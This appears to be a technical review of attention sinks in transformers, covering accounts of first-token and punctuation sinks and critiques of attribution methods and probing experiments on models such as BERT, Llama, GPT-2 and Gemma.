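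The paper's last piece of evidence is a plot of one head's outputs, with a cone around the shared direction that contains 90% of the later tokens' value vectors. The shortest outputs lie outside the cone when the first token is intact and inside it when that token's value vector is set to zero. One would expect zeroing to have this effect in any head, because without the first token an output is a sum of the other value vectors with positive weights, and a sum of vectors inside a cone also lies inside it. The plot shows what the subtraction does to the outputs, but not that the model depends on it.

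### Where the output is shortest

If a sink worked only by having a short value vector, one might expect the output to be shortest when the sink gets all the attention. Cunningham and Cirone found that the minimum comes earlier. They explain this with a formula for the length of the output:

$$\lVert o_i\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 s^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the first token and $s$ is the length of its value vector. The length of the weighted average of the other value vectors is $\kappa$, and $\gamma$ is the dot product of that average with the first token's value vector. The formula is exact for a single query token, and Cunningham and Cirone treat $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ as constant within a head, which fits their data fairly well. (In the main text they define $\kappa$ as the average length of the other vectors, but the derivation requires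 the length of their average, which is shorter unless they all point the same way.)

They attribute the early minimum to the opposing directions, that is, to a negative $\gamma$. But the slope of the formula at $\alpha = 1$ is

$$\frac{d\lVert o_i\rVert^2}{d\alpha}\bigg|_{\alpha=1} = 2(s^2 - \gamma)$$

If this is positive, the output gets longer as the weight approaches 1, so its length is smallest at some weight below 1. The condition is $\gamma < s^2$, and the paper's appendix gives an equivalent one. It also holds for vectors at right angles ($\gamma = 0$) and for vectors that are slightly aligned, so a minimum below full attention is not evidence that the vectors point in opposing directions.

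Opposition does affect where the minimum lies and how low it is:

$$\alpha_{\min} = \frac{\kappa^2-\gamma}{\kappa^2-2\gamma+s^2}$$

With the lengths from the drift calculation ($s = 0.1$ and $\kappa^2 = 0.2$) and vectors at right angles, the output is shortest at a first-token weight of 0.95, where it is 2% shorter than at full attention. With the opposing vectors ($\gamma = -0.02$), it is shortest at a weight of 0.88, where it is 20% shorter than at full attention. Both differences are small compared with the drop in length from 0.45 with no attention to the first token to 0.1 with full attention. Most of the suppression in this example comes from the short value vector, consistent with the passive account.

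The formula also explains why the sign of a contribution is a poor guide to suppression. When the output is shortest, it is at right angles to the difference between the first token's value vector and the average of the others. Both vectors then have the same dot product with the output, so the first token's contribution equals its attention weight. In the two-token example, both are 0.95 at this point. The first token can therefore contribute positively, as it does on average in Llama-3.1-8B, and still suppress the output.

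The passive and active accounts are also closer than they may seem. If a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, its output is exactly zero only if that token's value vector points opposite to the average of the other tokens' value vectors and is a ninth as long. So when a head can't move all its attention to the sink, an opposing value vector there makes the no-op more complete by cancelling some of what the other tokens contribute. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit on how long a sink's value vector can be when a head attends strongly to it and adds almost nothing.

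### Sinks as a limit on mixing

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) offers a third account, which argues that sinks stop a deep model from mixing its tokens too much. Each attention layer blends information from different tokens, and too much blending would make their vectors nearly alike. Barbero and colleagues derive an upper bound on how strongly a change in one token's initial vector can affect another token's final vector. To compute the bound, they multiply the attention weights along each route through the layers and add up the results. If heads give most of their attention to the first token, little is left for the other routes. In a decoder, the first token can't attend to later ones, so information about them can't spread through it.

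To test this, they changed one word in a passage about Shakespeare ("greatest" to "best") and measured how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. The change affected the other tokens' vectors much more without the start marker. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in the model trained on 128-token texts and much more common in those trained on longer texts, although all the models reached a similar loss.

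In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average rises from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Barbero and colleagues expected this because deeper models mix more often. The trends with model size and text length also fit the no-op account. Larger models may have more specialised heads, which would need a no-op more often, and longer texts contain more tokens that are irrelevant to a given head.

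They also describe a head in Gemma 7B that looks like a no-op in practice. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. Unlike with most of BERT's heads, one can check whether this head attends to the sink when its function doesn't apply, but it is only one example.

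### Telling the three accounts apart

The accounts make different predictions about some changes to a model:

| Change | Passive no-op | Limit on mixing | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the first token | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Set its value vector to zero, but keep its attention | No harm | No harm | Harm |
| Add a sink without a value vector | First token loses its attention | First token loses its attention | First token keeps some attention |

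Removing the first token does serious harm, but this doesn't distinguish between the accounts. When Barbero and colleagues trained a model with a start marker always in first position and then left the marker out, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The model had never seen a text without the marker, so losing the sink may not be the only cause of the increase.

Setting the value vector to zero is more informative. Besides the perplexity test on Llama, there is a test in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, which used two Qwen3 models and nine benchmarks:

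| Heads with the first token's value vector set to zero | 8B: MMLU | 8B: average | 14B: MMLU | 14B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 70.4 | 79.1 | 66.9 |
| All | 50.3 | 64.1 | 74.7 | 65.9 |
| Only those giving it more than 75% of their attention | 75.5 | 70.4 | 79.1 | 67.1 |

The second row shows a drop of 25 points on MMLU, which is a large loss, although the paper calls it negligible. In the heads with the strongest sinks, however, the first token's value vector made no difference to the averages. An opposing vector could cancel the most drift in these heads, so the result favours the passive account for them. The loss must come mainly from heads that attend less to the first token, where its value vector may be a useful constant or carry information.

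This doesn't refute the suppression account for Llama. The researchers set the vector to zero only after the model had stored its keys and values, so the prompt's own tokens had probably already been updated normally. Small changes that would show up in perplexity may also not show up in benchmark scores. Repeating the perplexity test on only the heads with the strongest sinks would show whether the two results conflict.

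Experiments with sinks that have no value vector give mixed results. Su and colleagues report that adding 1 to the softmax denominator reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%, which suggests that an opposing vector was mostly unnecessary. But the learned sinks in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* only partly replaced the first token, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports the same for DeepSeek-V4. The suppression account could explain the partial replacement, but so could any other use of the first token's value vector.

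Fesser and colleagues ran a more discriminating test on vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches. For sinks with short value vectors, setting the vector to zero or replacing it with another sink's made little difference, but replacing it with an ordinary token's vector was disruptive, as was removing the attention to the sink. This fits the view that these sinks are passive no-ops. Other sinks in the same models had value vectors of ordinary length and added a shared vector to many tokens, and removing that contribution changed the results.

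The answer may also depend on the architecture. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studied sinks among the image tokens of vision-language models. In models with full attention, removing these sinks' contributions hardly changed the direction of the output (a cosine of at least 0.98). In Gemma-4, where some layers attend only to a local window and can't reach the text's sink, the image sinks had value vectors of ordinary length, and removing their contributions changed the output's direction much more (cosines between 0.02 and 0.67).

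## Attributing a prediction to token pairs

A contribution weight describes what a key token adds to a head's output, but the rest of the model may not use that contribution. *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) applied integrated gradients to BERT's attention weights to find the token pairs that affect the model's answer. The method, AttAttr, gives a pair a high score only if the head puts weight on it and the answer depends on that weight.

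### Scaling the attention up from zero

AttAttr multiplies all the attention weights in one layer by a number $t$ that rises from 0 to 1. At 0 the layer's heads pass on nothing, and at 1 they work normally. The attribution of a pair is its weight multiplied by the average gradient along the way:

$$\text{Attr}_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(tA)}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}\, dt$$

Here $A$ contains all the layer's attention weights, and $F$ is the model's output for the answer being explained. Hao and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps. With enough steps, the attributions in a layer add up to $F(A) - F(0)$, the difference the layer's attention makes to that output.

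In "Rain fell.", the first number of the head's output is 1.11. Suppose the answer's score equals this number up to a ceiling of 0.5. The score is then at its ceiling, so a small change in any weight has no effect and all the ordinary gradients are zero. This is called saturation. Integrated gradients avoid this problem because the path starts below the ceiling. The score rises until $t$ reaches 0.45 and then stays at 0.5. For "Rain", the gradient is 4 on the first 45% of the path and 0 on the rest, so the average is 1.80.

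| Key token | Weight | Gradient at full weight | Average gradient on the path | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rain" | 0.24 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.44 |
| "fell" | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full stop | 0.67 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The attributions add up to 0.5, the whole score. The full stop has two thirds of the attention but only 12% of the attribution.

### The evidence on [SEP]

Hao and colleagues report the same pattern for [SEP] in a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI. They show one head's attention and attribution maps for a sentence pair that the model classifies as a contradiction. The attention weights between [SEP] and other tokens are large, but their attributions are small. The largest attributions link "don't" in the first sentence to "I know" in the second. They show this for only one head and one example, and don't count attributions by token type.

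Hao and colleagues' pruning experiments cover much more data, but they test whole heads. They scored each head by its largest attribution, averaged over 200 examples, and removed the lowest-scoring heads first. With 10% of the heads left, accuracy on MNLI was about 60%, compared with about 40% when they ranked heads by the ordinary gradient multiplied by the weight. This difference supports integrating the gradient over the path. However, a head that attends mostly to [SEP] can still score high because of one strong pair of words, so the result provides little evidence about the [SEP] pairs.

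Removing heads ranked by their average attention score changed accuracy less than removing heads ranked by attribution. If that score is the plain average over all token pairs, this is a poor comparison, because each row of attention weights sums to one and the average is therefore the same for every head.

In a third experiment, Hao and colleagues extracted the token pairs with the largest attributions from 3,000 examples and inserted those tokens into other texts to mislead the model. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence cut accuracy on MNLI's entailment examples from 82.9% to 0.8%. Of the 15 sets of tokens they list for MNLI and the film reviews of SST-2, one includes [CLS] and none includes [SEP] or a punctuation mark. This fits the example head, but they list only the most successful sets, and [SEP] may be of little use for such an attack.

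### What the starting point hides

A low attribution for [SEP] doesn't show that the token is unnecessary to the model. The small gradients in Clark and colleagues' test didn't show this either, and summing gradients along this path doesn't solve the problem. The path starts from heads that add nothing, and under the no-op account a head that attends to [SEP] also adds nothing, so there is no difference to attribute to [SEP].

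A different starting point, or baseline, can reveal the effect. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* starts the path with all logits at zero, so every visible key begins with equal weight and the weights sum to one at every step. The paper uses this path to explain single attention weights, but it could also explain a model's answer. The following table applies it that way to "Rain fell.", with the score equal to the output's first number and no ceiling.

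| Starting point | Score at the start | "Rain" | "fell" | Full stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights zero | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.13 | 1.11 |
| All logits zero | 1.40 | 0.81 | 0 | −1.10 | −0.29 |

From the second starting point, the full stop has the largest effect of the three tokens. It lowers the score by drawing attention away from "Rain". This baseline also has a weakness, because adding a constant to every logit in a row changes the attributions even though it leaves the weights unchanged. Subtracting the row's average first changes the three attributions to 0, 0.26 and −0.55. The full stop still has the largest effect, but the size of that effect depends on the arbitrary choice of constant.

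There are also reasons to start from zero attention. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, recommends a baseline for which the model's score is near zero, so that the attributions explain the prediction itself. For text, it uses word vectors of zero. No real text has such vectors, but training tends to give unimportant words short ones, so a zero vector can stand for an unimportant word. Zero attention in a single layer may not bring the score near zero, because the residual connection still carries every token's vector forward. In *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020), zero attention simulates pruning the head.

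Any zero baseline also hides inputs that are close to zero. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes this for images, where dark objects hardly appear in the attributions because each pixel's average gradient is multiplied by its near-zero value. In attention, a word with a weight near zero likewise gets little attribution, even if the answer depends on that weight staying low.

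*LIG* (2026), which attributes a layer's output to the tokens entering it, tests a baseline made from the token's own input vector. With this baseline, the token's attribution to itself is always zero, so the method substitutes the self-attribution from a zero baseline, rescaled to match the other tokens' attributions. A measurement of how much separators contribute to themselves would therefore partly reflect this correction.

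### What a deep position contains

AttAttr's pairs link positions within one layer, but from the second layer on, each position already contains information from other tokens. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, traced head outputs all the way back to the original tokens. They took the gradient of head output $o_i$ with respect to each token's initial vector $x_j$ and divided its size by the total for all tokens:

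$$\text{share}_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial o_i / \partial x_j \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial o_i / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

They applied this to 1,800 MNLI examples of at most 64 tokens, short enough that the value vectors normally determine the attention weights uniquely. As a check, they first traced each output back only to the vectors entering the same layer. The vectors' shares of the output had a correlation above 0.85 with the attention weights in 90% of the heads. When they traced the outputs back to the original tokens, the correlation fell below 0.5 for most heads after four layers. In the last four layers, the median was below 0.25.

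BERT's early layers attend more to preceding tokens and its later layers more to following ones. But when attention is traced back to the original tokens, the later layers draw on both sides about equally, because the representations of the following tokens already contain earlier context.

The close match within a layer follows almost automatically from the method, so it is less reassuring than it looks. If the attention weights are held fixed, the gradient of the output with respect to token $j$'s vector is $\alpha_{ij}$ times the value matrix, so its size is the attention weight times a constant. A separator with a value vector of zero would still get its full share of the attribution. The method measures how sensitive the output is to a token, while AttAttr also accounts for what the token contributes to the output.

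Pascual and colleagues find that in heads that attend mainly to [SEP] and [CLS], the vertical stripes disappear when they trace the outputs back, and the shares spread across the text. They infer that BERT stores general context in [SEP] and that heads retrieve it from there. But the shares always sum to one, so gradients of 3, 2 and 1 give the same shares as gradients of 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001. A head that retrieves a summary from [SEP] could therefore look the same as one that adds almost nothing.

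The finding that information mixes across positions is more secure. Brunner and colleagues applied the same gradient method to whole layers to measure how much of a position's vector comes from its original token. The median is 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributes more than the original one at 30% of positions. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs keep more of their original input than determiners, prepositions, pronouns and symbols.

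So a position labelled "full stop" in a deep layer contains more than the full stop, and a strong pair of "verb" and "full stop" there may have little to do with the punctuation mark. But the label is still informative. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the original ones, and it identified the right token among those in the text 93% of the time, so a small share of the vector is apparently enough to preserve a token's identity.

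### Splitting the similarity of two sentences

Pair attribution can also link tokens in different texts. A sentence encoder turns each text into one vector, an embedding, and the dot product of two embeddings measures how similar the texts are. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) splits this dot product into terms, one for each pairing of a token from the first text with a token from the second.

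They begin with a reference input made only of padding tokens and subtract its embedding from all embeddings. The reference then has an embedding of zero and a similarity of zero to every text. Next, they move in a straight line from the reference $r$ to the text $a$ and average how the embedding $e$ responds to each token's vector:

$$u_i = \left(\int_0^1 \frac{\partial e(r + t(a-r))}{\partial x_i}\,dt\right)(a_i - r_i)$$

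This gives one vector $u_i$ for each token of the first text, and together these vectors add up to the text's embedding. The second text $b$ yields vectors $w_j$ in the same way. The similarity is then the dot product of two sums:

$$e(a) \cdot e(b) = \sum_i \sum_j u_i \cdot w_j$$

The term $u_i \cdot w_j$ is the attribution of the pair. The expansion has the same form as the one for two head outputs in BERT, but here each vector reflects all of the model's computation from the chosen layer to the embedding.

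The split is exact for the adjusted model, but that model is somewhat less accurate. The researchers had to retrain their encoders with the shifted embeddings and with a dot product in place of the usual cosine. The best standard model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.876 with human judgements. The adjusted version reached 0.859 when scored by cosine, but only 0.826 when scored by the dot product, which the method splits.

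In practice, Möller and colleagues also couldn't trace this model's scores back to the original words. At layer 9, 50 steps brought the sum within about 0.005 of the true score. Layer 7 needed 1,000 steps, and 2,500 were too few for earlier layers. The tokens in their pairs are therefore positions in deep layers, where each position mixes content from multiple tokens, as in the later layers of BERT.

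Pairs involving nouns and verbs dominate the largest attributions. The top 5% of pairs add up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation is 133 percentage points. Bringing the standard deviation below 5% takes at least 78% of the pairs, and bringing it below 2% takes at least 92%. A list of the strongest pairs can thus show which parts of speech stand out without explaining the score of any particular sentence pair.

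### Separators in sentence similarity

*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) includes [CLS] and [SEP] in its count. Its method, BiLRP, also multiplies two sets of token contributions, but obtains them by passing relevance backwards through the model layer by layer. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) compares the two methods in these terms. BiLRP treats the attention weights as constants, so a separator gets credit for what it passes on, but not for drawing attention away from other tokens.

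To check BiLRP, they trained a BERT model to count matching nouns in two sentences, so that they knew which token pairs should matter. BiLRP's attributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct pairs, compared with 0.67 for comparing the token vectors directly. They then summed the attributions by type over 1,379 sentence pairs.

| Model | Correlation with human judgements | Strongest pairs of types, in order |
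|---|---|---|
| BERT, using the vector at [CLS] | 0.20 | noun–noun, noun–verb, noun–[SEP] |
| BERT, averaging all token vectors | 0.47 | [SEP]–[SEP], noun–noun, noun–verb |
| SBERT, trained for similarity | 0.85 | noun–noun, noun–[SEP], noun–verb |

These totals understate the contribution of [SEP] because they don't correct for the number of pairs. If two sentences contain three nouns each, they form nine noun–noun pairs but only one [SEP]–[SEP] pair. Even so, the [SEP]–[SEP] pair has the largest total in the second model.

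The low attributions in AttAttr don't necessarily contradict this, because the two models use [SEP] differently. A BERT classifier predicts from the [CLS] vector, so [SEP] can affect the prediction only through attention. When the model averages all token vectors, the [SEP] vector contributes directly to the embedding. Every pair of sentences has a [SEP]–[SEP] term, so if its size hardly varies, it raises all similarity scores without helping to rank them. In SBERT, which predicts human judgements much better, the [SEP]–[SEP] pair matters far less.

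The noun–[SEP] pairs are harder to dismiss because they also rank high in the first model. That model uses only the vector at [CLS], so [SEP] can affect its prediction only through attention. This is some evidence that [SEP] passes on more than AttAttr's example suggests, although the model predicts similarity poorly.

### Negative terms and saturation

The few strongest pairs are an unreliable guide to the total score, partly because many attributions are negative (38% at layer 11 of Möller and colleagues' best model). For example, if four pairs have attributions of 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the total score is 0.8. The strongest pair alone gives 113% of that score, the strongest two together give 50%, and the strongest three give 88%.

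Möller and colleagues interpret negative terms as mismatches that count against the matches. In one example, the word "poorly" reverses the meaning of a sentence and lowers its similarity to the other sentence. This reading is plausible, but the sign of a term also depends on the reference, because each token's vector $u_i$ describes a change from padding. At the output layer, 95% of the attributions are positive, and the effect of "poorly" is no longer visible. Signs should therefore be compared only within one layer and with one reference.

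Saturation can also produce a strong pair from two words that have no particular connection. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, applied integrated gradients twice to measure how much one word changes the importance of another. The resulting terms, called integrated Hessians, add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. Suppose either of two words alone would raise a score from 0 to 1, and both together also raise it only to 1:

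$$f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$$

Integrated Hessians give each word 0.75 for itself and −0.25 for its interaction with the other word. The two interactions bring the total from 1.5 down to 1. The words can interact without either attending to the other, since they only have to affect the same score.

Janizek and colleagues found this pattern in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Several negative adjectives in one review interact positively, because each matters less when the others are present. In "this movie was not bad", "not" and "bad" also interact positively, but here the interaction reflects a real dependence between the two words. A list of strong pairs doesn't distinguish these cases, so one has to test the words separately and together.

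### Pair attribution in decoders

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to attribute a decoder's predictions to token pairs and then count the strongest pairs by token type. *LayerCake* tested blocking on whole token types rather than individual pairs, and Draye and colleagues traced individual pairs for only one prompt.

The closest result is probably Vasileiou and Eberle's analysis of SGPT, a sentence encoder built on a GPT-style decoder. For biomedical sentences, they list the five strongest token pairs at high similarity and the five strongest at low similarity. None includes a separator or punctuation mark. Most link content words or the names of molecules, such as "miR-223" and "regulates", while two include "of". Ten pairs are too few to estimate how common each token type is, and measuring similarity between two texts is a different task from predicting the next word.

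In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) removed earlier tokens, measured how this affected the generated text, and used the results to learn how much weight to give each head's attention. The weighted attention then predicts a token's influence about as well as methods that need many removals for each text. The scores are for single tokens rather than pairs, but they could still be sorted by token type.

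The choice of baseline would matter even more in such a count than it does for BERT. The first token in Llama-3.1-8B has a very short value vector, so it would probably get little attribution with a baseline of zero attention. A baseline of equal attention would also give it attribution for the weight it takes from other tokens. Reporting both would separate the effect of the first token's value vector from the effect of reducing attention to other tokens.

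## Punctuation as a store of context: probing and removal tests

If a count of token pairs showed that commas matter to a decoder's predictions, the reason might be information that their vectors have picked up from the preceding words, rather than the commas themselves. According to the main alternative to the no-op account, heads attend to punctuation because its vectors contain this context.

The storage account is most plausible in a decoder. In "Rain fell. Then the sun came out.", the first full stop is the earliest position from which a head can attend to the whole opening sentence, punctuation included. The full stop has little meaning of its own, which leaves room in its vector for a summary. A head at a later position can then retrieve that summary with one large attention weight instead of many small ones on the words. Punctuation also appears at regular intervals in most texts,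 so there is usually a place to store a summary.

Both accounts can hold for the same comma. Each head multiplies the comma's vector by its own value matrix, which may turn a vector full of context into almost nothing in one head and pass the context on in another. For a head that uses the comma in only one of these ways, the accounts make different predictions:

| Test | No-op | Storage |
|---|---|---|
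| Reconstruct the earlier text from the mark's vector | No reason to expect success | Succeeds |
| See what the mark itself attends to | Itself or another sink | The words before it |
| Erase the mark's vector | Harm, because attention moves to the words | Harm, because the summary is lost |
| Erase everything except the marks | The answer is lost | The answer survives |
| Swap in the same mark's vector from another text | Little change | The model answers from the other text |

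Erasing a punctuation mark's vector can't show whether the mark stores context or serves as a no-op target for attention, because both accounts predict that erasing it will harm the model. BERT's [SEP] attends mostly to itself and the other [SEP], which favours the no-op account, but a comma in a decoder may behave differently.

### Reconstructing the earlier text from one token

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the earlier text they could recover from a single token. They took the token's vectors from all layers of a model and combined them into one vector, $e_i$, with a small trained network. A trainable copy of the model then had to reproduce the text before the token from $e_i$ alone. The token's score is

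$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where $w_1$ to $w_{i-1}$ are the earlier tokens. A low score means that the token's vectors contain a lot of context. The researchers trained the system on simple stories, textbooks and code, and applied it to random passages from Wikipedia.

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that determiners and punctuation had the lowest average scores in all the OPT, Phi and Llama models they examined. Prepositions also scored low, while nouns scored highest. The researchers suggest that models may use the low-scoring tokens to collect the meaning of a passage.

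A decoder also uses every token's vector to predict the next token, which could explain the ranking even if no later token attended to those vectors. After "the", the model usually needs to predict a noun or an adjective, which depends on what the text is about. After a full stop, it has to begin a new sentence. After a noun, the next token is often a preposition or a punctuation mark, which depends more on grammar. The low scores of determiners fit this explanation better than the storage account, since "the" comes before its noun and would be an odd place to store a summary of a clause.

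The score combines all layers, so it can't show at which layer the context appears. Separate probes for each layer would help distinguish the two explanations. If the token stores context for later layers, that context has to be present early enough for them to use it, while context for the token's own prediction is useful up to the last layer.

The same study found that tokens with more context change more linearly between layers, meaning that a single matrix shared by all tokens predicts their vectors at the next layer more accurately. This would be consistent with a store of context that later layers mostly don't change. But the correlation varies widely, from 0.56 in Gemma-2-9B to 0.15 in Mistral-7B and 0.05 in Llama-3-8B.

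### Deleting punctuation from the text

Razzhigaev and colleagues then deleted minor tokens from the input and measured the effect on two tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. In BABILong-4k, the model has to find and combine facts scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of text, mostly irrelevant passages from books. The table gives the average loss of accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Before the deletions, their average accuracy was 40.3% on MMLU and 38.7% on BABILong-4k.

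| Deleted tokens | Loss on MMLU (points) | Loss on BABILong-4k (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Punctuation | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Stopwords (common function words) | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| Those GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 2.4 | 4.5 |

Removing punctuation does little harm on MMLU, where no model lost more than 1.4 points, but on BABILong-4k the losses range from 2.9 to 5.1 points. Removing articles does less harm there, and Llama-3-8B did just as well without them. Razzhigaev and colleagues also list commas in their abstract among the tokens whose removal does harm, but they never deleted commas alone.

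These losses are poor evidence for storage. When a full stop is deleted, the words it may have summarised are still there, and another token, such as the first word of the next sentence, could collect the same information. So the storage account doesn't clearly predict a loss, while several other explanations do. Deleting function words can change the meaning of a sentence. Without full stops, it is harder to tell where a fact in BABILong-4k ends and a passage from a novel begins. Text without punctuation is also rare in the models' training data, and the no-op account predicts some harm as well, because the heads lose possible sinks.

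The researchers instructed GPT-4o to delete stopwords and punctuation only where this left the meaning intact. On BABILong-4k, however, this lowered two models' scores more than deleting all stopwords and punctuation did. Mistral-7B scored 31.2% instead of 31.4%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 30.8% instead of 32.2%. If the harm came from losing stored context, deleting fewer tokens shouldn't make it worse. A text with only some of its stopwords and punctuation may be more irregular than one with none.

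One could test for unfamiliarity by training the models briefly on text without punctuation. If the losses then disappeared, the unusual input would have caused them. One could also leave the text unchanged and alter only the vectors inside the model.

### Erasing and swapping the vectors

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) took this second approach. They fine-tuned three decoders to answer "True", "False" or "Unknown" to short logic puzzles from the RuleTaker dataset, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"

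Researchers set the vectors of full stops and question marks to zero after one layer and let the later layers continue. If accuracy collapsed, they called these tokens necessary at that layer. They also set all *other* vectors to zero and called the punctuation sufficient if accuracy stayed high.

| | GPT-2 small | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 1.3 billion | 2 billion |
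| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Layers where punctuation is sufficient | 7 to 11 | First and last | 12, 15 and 17 |
| Layers where it is both necessary and sufficient | 5 of 12 | 1 of 24 | None |

In GPT-2's last five layers, then, the punctuation vectors contain everything the model needs for its answer. This is weaker support for the storage account than it seems, because most of it comes from the question mark, which is the last token of the example prompt. A decoder fine-tuned as a classifier normally computes its answer from the last token's vector. If GPT-2 does so here, the question mark must be necessary and sufficient after the last layer, as any word in its place would be, because no other vector can still affect the answer.

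The full stops are a better test of storage. On their own, they are necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4, and they are sufficient in layer 7. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information passes from the full stops to the question mark in layer 7.

In DeepSeek, punctuation is sufficient but not necessary after the last layer, which is odd. If the model computes its answer from a single vector, that vector either belongs to a punctuation mark or doesn't, so punctuation should be both necessary and sufficient, or neither. One possible reason is that a model whose deciding vector is zero gives the same answer to every question and is right whenever that answer is correct. Interpreting the accuracies therefore requires knowing how often each answer is correct.

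#### Full stops that keep words out

Another GPT-2 result supports the no-op account. After layer 4, the question mark's vector alone is enough for high accuracy, so it already contains what the model needs. Yet accuracy is low when only the full stops' vectors are set to zero and all the words are intact. When the researchers kept the full stops at zero and restored more and more of the other tokens, from one in fifteen to four in five, accuracy fell gradually.

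Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. This is close to what we would expect if full stops were sinks. Without them, later heads would attend more to the words and add unwanted information to the question mark's vector, but there would be little to add when the words' vectors are also zero. The full stops may therefore be necessary at this layer because they keep information out, although GPT-2's main sink, the first token, was presumably still available in some of these runs.

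#### Answers from another text

The swapping test is harder to explain unless punctuation stores context. Suppose the model reads "Dave is nice. Fiona is grey. If someone is happy, they are cool." After a chosen layer, the researchers replace the vector of the first full stop with the full-stop vector from "Ben is purple." They ask the model whether Ben is purple. The text never mentions Ben, so if the model answers "True", the information must have come through the full stop.

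In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the other text was a little above 20% at most layers but rose to about 60% at layer 4. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect. Because some answers match by chance, DeepSeek's peak is better compared with 20% than with zero, but the rise of about 40 points is still large.

They also swapped the words of the first sentence but not its full stop. In all three models, this had a large effect at early layers and a much smaller one after that. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, the drop came at about the layer where swapping the full stop had the most effect. This is what one would expect if the information moves from the words to the full stop, and it is the best evidence here that a punctuation mark can act as a store. The store also seems to be temporary, because swapping the full stop has much less effect at later layers.

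Chauhan and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the differences between the models. The first is the length of text each model can handle, which they say is shortest for GPT-2, longer for DeepSeek and longest for Gemma. But their own comparison lists 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 16,000 for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma, which puts DeepSeek above Gemma. The second is that Gemma was trained partly to imitate a larger model.

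The fine-tuning method may matter too. The researchers trained all of GPT-2's weights on RuleTaker, but for DeepSeek and Gemma they used LoRA, which learns only a small adjustment to the weights. GPT-2 may therefore have learned to use full stops this way from thousands of short puzzles in which every fact ends with one. The method can't explain the difference between DeepSeek and Gemma, though, since both used LoRA. Running the swap on a larger model with all its weights fine-tuned would separate the effect of size from that of training.

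### Separators that label a segment

In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose that separators "catch, tag, and release" tokens, rather than acting as no-ops or summaries. A sink draws the attention of a group of tokens (catch). Its value vector then adds the same component to each of them (tag). The tokens carry this component into later layers, where other heads can use it to identify the group (release).

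Zhang and colleagues think the older accounts may be right about the first token but don't explain later sinks, whose positions depend on the text. A head that needs to add nothing can already attend to the first token, so the no-op account gives no reason for other sinks to appear.

#### A worked example

They show how such a mechanism could solve the simple task of averaging the numbers that come after a [SEP] token. Each token has a vector of two numbers, a value followed by a tag. In the example sequence 5, [SEP], 1, 3, the right answer is 2, and the [SEP] vector is (0, −30).

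| Token | Initial vector | After the first layer | Weight in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (5, −1) | (5, 0) | 0 |
| [SEP] | (0, −30) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 29) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (3, −1) | (3, 29) | 0.5 |

In the first layer, the logit of two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. For the 3, the logits are 16 with the 5, 30 with [SEP], 4 with the 1 and 10 with itself, so almost all its attention goes to [SEP]. The value matrix drops the first number and reverses the sign of the second, so [SEP] adds (0, 30) to every token that attends to it. The 5 comes before [SEP] and can't attend to it, so it doesn't receive that vector.

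In the second layer, the last token compares tags. Its logit is 29 × 29 = 841 with each tagged number and 0 with the other tokens. It therefore splits its attention evenly between the 1 and the 3 and averages their first numbers to get 2.

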